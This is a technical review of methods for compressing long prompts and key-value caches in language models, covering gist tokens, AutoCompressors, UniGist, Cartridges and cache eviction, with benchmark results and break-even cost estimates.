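These results show that good memory vectors exist, but a recurrent model has to write its memory in a single pass, without running gradient descent on each text. Kuratov and colleagues put the practical limit for lossless compression with a trained encoder at roughly ten tokens per vector. They tested only whether the model could recite the text, and a vector that works for reciting might not work for answering questions. Still, the gap between those ten tokens and the 1,568 stored by optimizing a vector for a single text suggests that the main problem for recurrent memory is learning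 what to write and how.

### Current long-context models

Full-attention models have improved greatly since the first BABILong results. Later in 2024, *BABILong* reported that GPT-4 answered at least 85% of QA1 questions correctly in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-2.5-70B did so up to 64,000. On QA2, every model scored below 85% once the facts were hidden in books.

More recent BABILong results come from smaller tests, so they provide little evidence about the strongest current models. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. The model averaged 74% on the first five tasks without book text and 60% at 4,000 tokens. When each token could attend only to a window of 256 tokens, the average at 4,000 tokens was 15%, which shows how much a model loses when it drops distant text without a working memory. *Diagnosing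 Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) also stops at 4,000 tokens. All three of its models did better with the full text than with passages selected by a search system, but with only 200 questions, the difference could be due to chance.

Other benchmarks show that very long inputs remain difficult. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score for finding information was 85.0 over lengths up to 128,000 tokens but 49.7 over lengths up to 1 million. Claude Opus 4.6's overall score fell the least, by 8.5%, compared with 24.3% for the average model. These models had no training on the specific tests, so their scores aren't comparable with those of ARMT.

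Recurrent memory can also be ordinary text. *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a language model reads a long document in chunks and rewrites a short set of notes after each one. People can read these notes, and the model needs no new tokens or matrices, but it has to generate the notes one token at a time. Like RMT's memory, the notes have a limited size, so the model still has to discard some information. Some systems add retrieval to work around this limit. According to *G-MemLLM* (2026), one of them, M+, trains a retriever together with the model and extends its usable memory to over 160,000 tokens.

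## How can a long prompt be compressed into a few tokens?

A model can store the information it needs from a prompt at a few added positions, called gist tokens, and the software can then discard the prompt. This is similar to recurrent memory, which carries information forward from segments the model has already processed. A single gist token can replace a short instruction with little loss of quality. Long documents are harder to compress, mainly because exact details get lost, but newer training methods preserve many of these details when each gist token replaces about four tokens of text.

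### Hiding the prompt behind a gist token

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, added one gist token to the vocabulary and put one or more copies of it between an instruction and its input. They then fine-tuned the model on instructions and responses as usual, except that positions after the gist tokens couldn't attend to positions before them.

Suppose the prompt consists of the four tokens "Translate", "into", "French" and a colon, and the input is "The cat". Each row of the table shows where one token can attend. A check mark means that attention is possible, a cross marks what the gist mask blocks, and the causal mask already blocks the empty cells:

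| | Translate | into | French | : | Gist | The | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translate** | ✓ | | | | | | |
| **into** | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
| **French** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| **:** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| **Gist** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| **The** | × | × | × | × | ✓ | ✓ | |
| **cat** | × | × | × | × | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Information about the word "French" can now reach the translation only through the gist token. To lower the loss, the model has to learn to store the instruction in the gist token's keys and values and to use them when it responds. After training, the software can process an instruction once, save the gist token's keys and values from every layer, and delete the instruction's keys and values.

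The saved keys and values work like a learned prefix in prefix tuning. Prefix tuning requires gradient descent for every task, but a gist model computes the prefix for a new instruction in one forward pass.

Encoder-decoder models such as FLAN-T5 need further restrictions because their encoder has no causal mask. The instruction and the gist token must not attend to the input, or their hidden states would change with every input and couldn't be reused. The decoder must not attend to the instruction either.

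Mu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B and the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XXL on about 130,000 examples generated by versions of GPT-3. They compared each gist model with a control model that could attend to the whole instruction, and had ChatGPT choose the better response. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which ChatGPT chose the response based on the compressed instruction, so 50 means that compression did not make responses worse. The keyword models received only the first token of the instruction's most distinctive word.

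| Model | Instructions seen in training | New instructions from the same source | New instructions written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, one gist token | 48.6 | 49.7 | 45.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, keyword | 34.5 | 29.3 | 24.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, no instruction | 31.5 | 25.4 | 22.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, one gist token | 50.8 | 46.2 | 42.5 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, keyword | 35.9 | 31.0 | 28.4 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, no instruction | 29.7 | 25.6 | 29.6 |

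Human raters compared responses to 100 of the instructions written by people. They preferred the LLaMA gist model's responses 52.3% of the time, which is consistent with no loss of quality. They preferred the FLAN-T5 gist model's responses only 40.6% of the time, with a confidence interval of 34.6% to 46.8%. The evidence that gisting preserves quality is therefore much stronger for LLaMA.

The paper's headline figure of 26-fold compression comes from replacing these same instructions, which averaged 26 tokens, with one gist token. It is little evidence that 100 gist tokens could replace 2,600 tokens of text. Using more gist tokens didn't help much with short instructions, and ten did worse than one in some cases, perhaps because of overfitting.

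Gist models sometimes lost details that the response had to repeat exactly. One instruction listed the categories for a news headline, including "Arts & Culture", and the FLAN-T5 gist model answered "Culture". The LLaMA gist model sometimes repeated itself for hundreds of tokens, which the control model didn't do.

### Why 40% fewer operations saved so little time

Mu and colleagues measured one forward pass under three conditions: processing the whole prompt, reusing the instruction's full KV cache, and reusing only the gist token's keys and values.

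| Model | Measure | No cache | Full instruction cached | Gist token cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Billions of operations | 915 | 553 | 552 |
| LLaMA-7B | Milliseconds | 23.4 | 22.1 | 21.8 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | Billions of operations | 716 | Not possible | 427 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | Milliseconds | 31.0 | Not possible | 29.7 |

Gisting cut floating-point operations by 40% in both models, but processing time fell by only 6.8% in LLaMA and 4.2% in FLAN-T5. A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model saves about 364 billion operations by skipping 26 tokens, close to the measured 362 billion. But the processor must read all of the model's weights from memory whether it processes a few tokens or a few dozen. With short inputs, this reading takes much of the time, and the arithmetic for 26 more tokens adds little.

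In LLaMA, almost all of the savings came from caching rather than compression. Caching the full instruction removed 362 billion operations. Replacing it with a gist token removed less than 1 billion more and cut the running time by another 1%. Compression mainly saves space, since 26 compressed instructions fit in the space of one uncompressed instruction. FLAN-T5 benefits more from compression because its states for an ordinary instruction depend on the input and can't be reused.

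### Hidden states or keys and values

Later compressors work on documents instead of instructions. *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoCompressors, which build on the Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT). After each segment, 50 summary tokens collect information, and their final hidden states become a soft prompt for later segments. RMT passes on only its latest memory, but an AutoCompressor keeps the summary vectors from every earlier segment. During training, the researchers varied segment lengths at random. They also stopped gradients after two compression steps, which saved enough memory to train a 2.7-billion-parameter model on 30,720-token texts with one processor.

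AutoCompressors train on ordinary next-token prediction over the whole document. Chevalier and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models this way, but for Llama-2-7B they trained only the summary tokens' embeddings and LoRA matrices for the attention weights. With no earlier context, the Llama model's perplexity was 5.40. Compressing 6,144 earlier tokens into 150 summary vectors, or about 41 tokens per vector, lowered it to 5.07. Using 512 tokens of plain text instead lowered it to 5.06, so each vector helped about as much as three or four plain-text tokens. A model with full attention to all 6,144 tokens reached 4.76.

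*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (2023) separates the compressor from the model that uses its output. A copy of the language model with LoRA matrices reads the text followed by learned memory tokens. The original model then receives the final hidden states of those tokens in place of the text. Training updates only the LoRA matrices and the memory tokens' embeddings. According to Kuratov and colleagues, training combines text reconstruction with language modeling, followed by fine-tuning on tasks. They report an effective compression ratio of 4, or four original tokens per vector.

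*When Less is More* (2026) describes this division into compressor and decoder as the prevailing approach. If the compressor turns a text of $L$ tokens into $M$ vectors $Z$, the decoder's probability of reconstructing it is

$$P(x\mid Z)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(x_t\mid x_{<t},Z)$$

and the compression ratio is $L/M$.

Activation Beacon, introduced in *Long Context Compression with Activation Beacon* (2024), spreads gist tokens evenly through the text instead of putting them all at the end of a segment. At a compression ratio of 4, a gist token follows every fourth token of text. The model keeps the gist tokens' keys and values from every layer, as in gisting, and discards those of the text once it finishes the segment. On questions about a single document, Llama-2-7B scored 34.9 with Activation Beacon and 34.8 when fine-tuned without compression, while the In-Context Autoencoder scored 19.5 and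 AutoCompressors 12.9. These methods differ in too many ways to tell from the scores which design choice matters.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained several designs on the same data in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*. They classify methods by what the model keeps (final hidden states or keys and values) and by where the gist tokens go. Coarse placement puts them at the end of a segment, and fine placement spreads them through it. They left out fine placement with hidden states because the model would have to finish processing each small piece before starting the next.

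| Method | What training changes | Training objective | What the model keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gisting | The language model and the gist token | Predict the response without attending to the instruction | Keys and values |
| AutoCompressors | All of OPT, or summary tokens and LoRA matrices in Llama 2 | Predict the next token throughout the document | Final hidden states |
| In-Context Autoencoder | Memory tokens and LoRA matrices in the encoder | Reconstruct the text and model language, then perform tasks | Final hidden states |
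| Activation Beacon design, as tested by Deng and colleagues | The language model and the gist tokens | Predict the next text token | Keys and values |

In Llama-3.1-8B, a final hidden state has 4,096 numbers, while one token's keys and values have 65,536 across all layers. Hidden states therefore take less space to store, but the model must run them through all its layers again, which produces a full set of keys and values. Gou (2026), in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, notes that precomputed states work with only one version of a model, so developers have to recompute them after an update.

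### Which tasks survive compression

Deng and colleagues continued the training of Llama-3.1-8B on 3 billion tokens with each design. The table shows scores on long texts. The first column is the original model, and the others give the compression ratio:

| Task | Full attention | Fine, keys and values, 4 | Fine, keys and values, 8 | Fine, keys and values, 32 | Coarse, keys and values, 4 | Coarse, hidden states, 4 |
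|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved passages | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 53.1 | 51.7 | 49.9 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 33.9 | 35.2 |
| Learning from many examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 29.4 |
| Code | 66.1 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 59.3 |
| Summaries | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 17.6 | 18.2 |
| Sorting documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
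| Exact recall from synthetic texts | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.2 |

With fine placement and a compression ratio of 4, the score for question answering hardly fell, while the score for exact recall fell by more than half. Deng and colleagues also count summarization among the tasks that compression hardly affects, but its score fell by 12% at a ratio of 4 and by 30% at a ratio of 8.

The placement of the gist tokens mattered more than the choice between hidden states and keys and values. Averaged over all seven tasks, fine placement at a ratio of 32 scored 31.0, about the same as coarse placement with keys and values at a ratio of 4 (30.9), which keeps eight times as many gist tokens. The coarse designs improved very little with more gist tokens, presumably because the tokens have trouble dividing the text among themselves. Every gist token at the end of a segment can attend to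 all of the segment's text, whereas fine placement gives each one a short stretch that no earlier gist token covers.

Compression did little harm on tasks with shorter texts, except on BBH, where the score fell from 64.8 to 59.2 at a compression ratio of 4. BBH answers can require several hundred tokens of reasoning, so the model has to rely on compressed versions of its own earlier steps, and errors can accumulate.

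To find out how much of the text the gist tokens hold, Deng and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from them. Even an 8-billion-parameter decoder recovered only 77.3% of tokens at a compression ratio of 4 and 39.9% at a ratio of 8. Much of the detail was apparently missing from the gist tokens, or at least stored in a form the decoder couldn't learn to read.

### How details get lost

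Deng and colleagues identify three failure patterns. In the first, "lost by the boundary", the model does worse at the start of a segment, where nearly everything before the current token is compressed. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 52% in the ordinary test to 31.9% when the answer started exactly at a boundary.

They call another pattern "lost if surprise". They inserted an invented fact, such as a favorite food, into documents that were mostly about one person. At a compression ratio of 8, the model recalled the food 50.7% of the time if the sentence was about that person, but only 35.8% if it was about an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At a ratio of 4, the difference almost disappeared (89.8% and 89.6%). The model therefore seems to drop unexpected details when space is short. This could be dangerous, because the exception in a contract or the unusual result in a medical record may matter most.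 *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) warns that losing rare details or qualifiers can lead to overconfident, incomplete answers.

"Lost along the way" is a failure that affects long strings. When the model had to copy a 32-digit identifier, it often got the first four digits right and then made a mistake. It got the full string right less than half as often as it got those four digits right. A model with full attention reliably copied the rest once it had found the beginning. A compressed string is spread over several gist tokens, so the model has to find and decode each one correctly.

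Deng and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which is fine-grained autoencoding. During training, a single-layer decoder has to reconstruct each short stretch of text from its gist token. The decoder is deliberately weak, so the gist token has to store the text in a form that is easy to decode.

The other remedy puts more weight on tokens that are hard to predict without earlier segments. If the original model gives token $x_i$ a much higher probability with the full context than with the current segment alone, that token counts for more in the loss:

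$$w_i\propto\exp\left(\min\left(\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{full context})}{P(x_i\mid\text{current segment})},\,\gamma\right)\right)$$

A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6 gets six times the weight of one that doesn't benefit, unless the cap $\gamma$ limits it. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would favor the tokens that need the context least, contrary to its own explanation.)

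At a compression ratio of 4, autoencoding raised exact recall from 40.6 to 62.0 and weighting raised it to 54.3, but using both was hardly better than autoencoding alone. Better training can apparently recover many details when compression is mild. At a ratio of 16, where each gist token replaces 16 tokens, the two methods together raised recall only from 13.8 to 14.9.

### Training without segments

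*UniGist* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by most of the same researchers, traced much of the problem to the segments themselves. It found that tokens near the end of a segment can rely on nearby uncompressed text, so most of the training loss does little to teach the model to use earlier gist tokens. In support of this explanation, most tokens barely attended to anything outside their own segment.

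UniGist processes the whole text in one training pass and applies the same rule at every position. A gist token follows every four text tokens, for example, and each position can attend only to

$$\text{attention sinks}\;\cup\;\text{all earlier gist tokens}\;\cup\;\text{nearby text}$$

A position at the end of a 32,000-token document can attend to roughly 8,300 positions instead of 32,000, including 128 learned attention sinks at the front and about 128 tokens of nearby text. Making the nearby window too small makes ordinary text harder to predict, but a window that is too large lets the model ignore the gist tokens.

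Each gist token also shares a position number with the text token after it, so that inserting gist tokens doesn't change the distances between words.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on HELMET, a set of long-context tests, with a compression ratio of 4:

| Task | Full attention, fine-tuned | UniGist | Activation Beacon | AutoCompressors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 72.7 | 71.3 | 67.9 | 64.7 |
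| Long documents | 43.8 | 45.5 | 40.6 | 36.4 |
| Many examples | 79.5 | 85.8 | 79.2 | 40.1 |
| Summaries | 26.8 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 16.5 |
| Sorting documents | 48.4 | 45.5 | 34.4 | 20.9 |
| Exact recall | 97.4 | 91.3 | 61.8 | 23.2 |
| Average | 61.4 | 60.4 | 51.8 | 33.6 |

UniGist closed most of the gap with full attention in exact recall and document sorting, and its perplexity no longer rose at regular boundaries. The weak recall of earlier methods at this ratio was therefore largely a training problem rather than a limit on what gist tokens can store. UniGist's summaries were still clearly worse than those produced with full attention. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, UniGist averaged 47.8, compared with 52.1 for full attention.

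Gist tokens can also go at the end of each sentence. *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) inserts them after every period, question mark or exclamation mark. With two gist tokens per sentence, a 6-token sentence has a compression ratio of 3 and a 40-token sentence a ratio of 20, so longer sentences are compressed more.

### Compression without added tokens

The largest of these training efforts suggests that compression may not need added tokens. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder to compress text for a 4-billion-parameter language model. The encoder processes 1,024 tokens at a time and averages its final hidden states over each block of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. A small network then converts each average into an input vector for the language model.

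Before the main training, Li and colleagues compared designs by training small models from scratch on 38 billion tokens each, with a compression ratio of 16. Averaging the encoder's hidden states worked as well as or better than collecting the information in designated learned tokens. The encoder can already control what goes into each hidden state before the averaging. This may be why the learned tokens had no advantage, even though they can in principle select what to keep, whereas an average treats every position equally.

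The final models were each trained on nearly 400 billion tokens. Texts alternated between compressed and ordinary stretches, and the loss was computed only on the ordinary ones. The researchers first trained the connecting network, then the encoder, and finally the language model as well. In early experiments, keeping the language model frozen or adapting it only with LoRA worked much less well, which may help explain the poor results of the In-Context Autoencoder.

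At a compression ratio of 16 and with 64,000 tokens of input, the system began its answer after 0.21 seconds and scored 66.25% on LongHealth5, a test on long medical records. Qwen3-0.6B, without compression, took 0.97 seconds and scored 32.75%. Compressing the input for a larger model was therefore faster and more accurate than giving the full input to a small one. At a ratio of 4, the system scored higher on LongBench than the 4-billion-parameter model without compression. However, the system had been trained much more, partly on answers from far larger models, so the higher score may not be due to compression.

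The language model can also retrieve the original text of a compressed passage. Li and colleagues divided the input into numbered chunks of 1,024 tokens and gave the model a tool that returns the full text of any chunk. At a compression ratio of 16, this made the model much better at finding isolated facts. The tool is a practical way to recover lost details, as long as the compressed version contains enough information for the model to identify the relevant chunk.

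They also compressed the model's own reasoning as it was generated. After the first 768 tokens, the encoder replaced the oldest 512 with 32 vectors, and it repeated this after every further 512 tokens. On the 5,000 MATH test problems, accuracy fell from 92.46% to 90.52%, while the longest sequence the model had to process shrank from 32,768 positions to 4,135. The model gave 97 more wrong answers, an increase of about a quarter, though the researchers call the compression nearly lossless.

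### How much can one vector hold?

When Kuratov and colleagues tuned a separate vector for each text, one vector was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens, far more than trained compressors put into one. They measured this capacity as the reduction in the model's uncertainty about a text:

$$C=H(\text{text})-H(\text{text}\mid\text{vector})$$

where $H$ is the total cross-entropy in bits. For Llama-3.1-8B, $C$ was about 4,900 bits for book passages and 4,500 for random words. If a passage contains fewer bits of uncertainty than this limit, the model can reproduce it from the vector. If it contains 6,000 bits, the vector removes about 4,900 and leaves 1,100. Random words reach the limit sooner because each one is harder to predict.

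Compression reduces the number of input positions the text takes up, but it doesn't save bytes. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8,192 bytes, slightly more than the text it encodes. Finding the vector also took up to 5,000 optimization steps, or 10 to 20 minutes for long texts and larger models.

An accuracy of 99% can also be misleading, because the test gives the model the correct previous tokens at every step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors were concentrated in the first two tokens. When the model generated the text by itself, an early mistake usually made the rest of the text wrong. With one set of Llama-3.1-8B vectors that had 99.1% accuracy in the original test, the model generated only 0.4% of tokens correctly.

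They avoided this by adding tokens to the target one at a time, each only after the model had reproduced all the earlier ones. With this method, one vector held an average of 1,438 tokens without errors, even in free generation, so the main capacity result holds under a stricter test.

But these vectors disrupt the model's other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues put a vector in front of the text it encoded, so the model still had all the original information. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, and on MMLU the model no longer produced valid answers. A random vector did little harm. When they stopped the model from attending to the tuned vector in the first few layers, accuracy on HellaSwag recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The vector seems to work by steering the early layers toward reproducing one passage, which interferes with everything else.

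A trained encoder, which gets only one pass over the text, would have trouble imitating the tuned vectors. Kuratov and colleagues found that repeated tuning runs on the same text produced widely scattered vectors, and that mixing two good vectors introduced errors. According to Tarasov and colleagues, nobody has yet found a way to make a single vector that lets a model both reproduce the text exactly and use its meaning.

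## How much key-value cache does compression save, and when does it pay?

In Llama-3.1-8B, a 10,000-token document takes up 1.31 GB of KV cache, at 131,072 bytes per token. Compressing it 26-fold would leave 385 gist tokens, which take up 50 MB. Compression requires extra computation once and saves memory on every query, so whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on how often people ask about the same text.

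### Memory before, during and after compression

Added tokens shrink the cache only if the software then deletes the keys and values of the text. Otherwise they enlarge it:

| What the cache holds | Positions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The document | 10,000 | 1.31 GB |
| The document and ten pause tokens | 10,010 | 1.31 GB |
| The document and ten memory tokens per 512 tokens of text | 10,200 | 1.34 GB |
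| The document with three pauses after every token | 40,000 | 5.24 GB |
| Gist tokens only, compression ratio 4 | 2,500 | 328 MB |
| Gist tokens only, compression ratio 26 | 385 | 50 MB |

Mu and colleagues reached a compression ratio of 26 only on short instructions, so the last row is a calculation rather than a measured result for documents. Adding three pauses per token, as in Catch Your Breath, quadruples the cache, though a free pause adds nothing to it.

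These sizes apply after compression. If the model processes the whole document before deleting anything, the cache peaks just before the deletion, at 12,500 positions and 1.64 GB for a compression ratio of 4. In that case, compression frees memory for answering questions, but it doesn't let a processor handle a document that was too long to fit in its memory.

In *Still*, O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues (2026) use a small trained network to compress a full cache. In the basic version, the model must build the full cache first, so peak cache size doesn't fall. They also tested a version that processes the text in chunks and keeps only the latest chunk uncompressed while it reads the next. With 1,024-token chunks and a compression ratio of 8, the example document would never need more than about 0.4 GB.

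Deleting entries doesn't always free memory either. Serving software usually allocates cache memory in blocks, and a block stays occupied as long as one of its tokens remains. If the software deletes three-quarters of the tokens at random and each block holds 16, only about 1% of the blocks become empty (0.75¹⁶). *vToken* (2026) moves the remaining tokens so that the software can reuse the space.

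### Cartridges: a cache trained for one body of text

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) uses far more computation on each text than a gist model does. A Cartridge is a small KV cache trained offline for one body of text, such as a company's annual report. It has $p$ positions, each with a trainable key and value in every layer, and takes as much memory as the cache of a $p$-token prompt. The model stays frozen, as in prefix tuning.

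Cartridges trained with next-token prediction on the text memorized it almost perfectly while using 107 times less memory than the full cache. But the model then answered other kinds of questions poorly, much as models did with the single vectors that Tarasov and colleagues tuned.

Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore train on synthetic conversations, a method they call self-study:

1. They put a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens in the model's context.
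2. One copy of the model gets a general instruction, such as to ask a question or request a summary, and writes a message. A second copy answers it.
3. They train the Cartridge so that the model makes the same predictions with the Cartridge as it did with the chunk.

If $Z$ is the Cartridge, $\tilde c$ the chunk and $x$ the conversation, the objective is

$$\min_Z\sum_{(x,\tilde c)}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid\tilde c,x_{<i})\,\|\,P_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)$$

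The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model with the chunk gives "March" a probability of 70% and "April" 30%. Ordinary next-token training would use only the word that came next, whereas this objective trains on both probabilities.

The training objective affects scores even when the conversations are the same. On MTOB, a test of translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, matching distributions raised chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences, from 24.9 to about 33. On LongHealth, the medical-records test, it raised accuracy from 47.6% to 51.3%. The starting values matter more. Cartridges that started from random vectors reached 29.9% on LongHealth, compared with 55.3% for those that started from the keys and values of the text's first $p$ tokens.

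Cartridges matched the quality of full context with 38.6 times less memory and 26.4 times higher peak throughput, averaged over the paper's benchmarks. The memory saving ranged from up to 10-fold on LongHealth to up to 100-fold on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. On MTOB, a Cartridge trained on a 484,000-token textbook scored 11 chrF points higher than Llama-8B did with the first 130,000 tokens in context. Llama-8B matched the Cartridge's score when given a 60,000-token version of the textbook that people had edited down to the relevant parts.

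The throughput figure applies to many users who each have a different text. To measure it, the researchers filled an H100 with as many caches as would fit and generated 128 tokens for each. Smaller caches let more users share the processor, but the measurement leaves out the compute needed to train the Cartridges.

Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained one Cartridge per document for Qwen3-8B and tested it on more kinds of text. The table shows scores when the model gets the right document or its Cartridge:

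| Test | No document | Full document | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| QuALITY (long stories and articles) | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| TechQA (technical support) | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 74.7 |
| FinQA (calculations from financial reports) | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 50.7 | 23.0 |

On LongHealth, most of the accuracy loss already appears at a compression ratio of 2, and a cache 50 times smaller lowers accuracy by only four more points. Much of the loss must therefore come from the training rather than from a lack of space. On FinQA, by contrast, answers depend on exact numbers in tables, and accuracy falls steadily as the Cartridge gets smaller.

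Cartridges trained separately also don't always work well together. Eyuboglu and colleagues got good results with pairs, but when Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 at once, accuracy on LongHealth fell from 73.6% to 26.0%, about the same as guessing. Training each Cartridge with the others present raised accuracy to 77.8%.

### Simpler methods at the same cache size

Eviction shrinks a cache without adding tokens. It scores each entry, usually by how much attention the entry receives, and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. Merging replaces similar entries with their average. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, eviction methods keep 96–99% of the full-cache score on LongBench with a quarter of the cache. UniGist keeps a similar 98% at the same ratio, though on a different benchmark.

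Plain eviction loses both the values of the entries it drops and their share of the attention, which matters more at high compression ratios. Suppose four entries have identical keys and the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. A head that attends to them gets their average, 5. If only the first entry is kept, the head gets 2. That entry also has only a quarter of the four entries' combined weight, so the rest of the context gets too much attention. Giving it a value of 5 and a weight of 4 would fix both errors.

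Attention Matching does this for a whole cache. In Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, the software keeps a subset $S$ of the $T$ original keys and then looks for weights $w_j$ and new values $\hat v_j$ such that

$$\sum_{j\in S}w_je^{s_j}\approx\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{s_j},\qquad
\frac{\sum_{j\in S}w_je^{s_j}\hat v_j}{\sum_{j\in S}w_je^{s_j}}\approx\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{s_j}}$$

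where $s_j$ is the score of key $j$ for a given query. The queries come from running the model on the text, for example while it repeats the text. Once the keys are chosen, both problems are least-squares fits, so no gradient descent is necessary.

The table compares methods at equal cache size on QASPER with Qwen3-4B. Scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100. The model scored 44.4 with the full cache and 10.4 without the paper the questions are about.

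| Share of the cache kept | Eviction (H2O+) | Eviction (KVzip) | Merging (KVMerger) | Attention Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 | 33.8 |
| 5% | 31.0 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 41.6 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 42.8 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 43.8 | 35.6 | 43.5 |

At 20%, KVzip does as well as Attention Matching, so refitting the values helps mainly at high compression.

Attention Matching also outscored Cartridges on QuALITY at a compression ratio of 50 and ran about 100 times faster. Zweiger and colleagues tested Cartridges on only 20 articles with default settings, and more training might have closed the gap. Cartridges did better on LongHealth at a ratio of 100. Its gradient descent can find keys that aren't in the original cache, an advantage that presumably grows as fewer positions remain.

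Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2026), in *The KV-Surgeon*, improved on Attention Matching by adjusting the remaining cache entries during deletion instead of only afterward. At a compression ratio of 50, KV-Surgeon averaged 65.1% across eight combinations of model and benchmark and took 145 seconds per text, while the most accurate version of Attention Matching averaged 63.2% and took 763 seconds. The full cache scored 74.0%, about nine points higher than KV-Surgeon. The main comparison doesn't include Cartridges.

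Learned components also do better in some comparisons. The network in *Still* uses learned query vectors that attend to the full cache and produce new keys and values. These vectors work much like gist tokens but are not part of the input sequence. O'Neill and colleagues compared *Still* with KV-Distill, which learns which original tokens to keep, on RULER, a synthetic test of long-context retrieval. With the same training data and cache size, *Still* scored 8 to 22 points higher in 16 of 18 settings. The other two settings, which combined the smallest cache size with long inputs, were statistical ties.

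When the compressor is a separate encoder, averaging is a strong alternative to learned tokens. Feldman and Artzi (2025) found in *No Mean Feat* that averaging neighboring hidden states clearly beat standard compression tokens across six models, especially at ratios up to 16. The encoder for averaging had no causal mask, while the standard tokens did, so the gain can't be attributed to averaging alone. Letting the compression tokens attend to one another in both directions improved them in most settings and made them competitive at a ratio of 128. Li and colleagues, who also favored averaging, found that joining the hidden states end to end worked even better at low ratios.

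Architectures that store less per token save memory without discarding any tokens. The example document would take up 5.24 GB in Vicuna-7B, 1.31 GB in Llama-3.1-8B and 655 MB in Qwen3.6-27B. Developers have to build in these savings before pretraining, but the savings then apply to every prompt. Compression still works on these architectures, but it frees less memory when the cache is already small. At a ratio of 26, it would free 1.26 GB in Llama but only 630 MB in Qwen. In Gemma-3-12B, where most layers attend only to nearby text, Zweiger and colleagues compressed only the other layers and needed slightly lower ratios to maintain quality.

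### How many queries repay the cost?

Let $C$ be the one-time cost of compressing a text, $a$ the cost of a query without compression and $b$ the cost of a query with it. After $N$ queries, the totals are $Na$ and $C+Nb$. They are equal at

$$N^*=\frac{C}{a-b}$$

Eyuboglu and colleagues report that training a Cartridge for Llama-8B takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors, or 14,400 processor-seconds. Suppose a query with the full text takes 2 processor-seconds. At 26.4 times the throughput, a query with the Cartridge would take 0.076 processor-seconds, saving 1.924, so the savings would equal the training time after about 7,500 queries. That takes about a week at 1,000 queries a day, or about a year at 20 a day. Training at night on processors that would otherwise sit idle takes less processor time away from other work. If the text or the model changes, a new Cartridge must be trained.

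Cheaper compression changes the answer completely. Zweiger and colleagues tested contexts of about 60,000 tokens from LongHealth, each with 100 questions. The table shows how much processor time compression would have to save on each question to break even:

| Method | One-time processor time | Saving needed per question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Matching, fastest version | 15 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
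| Attention Matching, most accurate version | 12 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Cartridge | 15 hours | 9 minutes |

The table gives only rough magnitudes because the models and processors differed. But no method could save nine minutes on a question that takes seconds to answer, so a Cartridge makes sense only if users will ask far more than 100 questions about the same text. Hardalov and colleagues have since made generating the training conversations up to 20 times more efficient.

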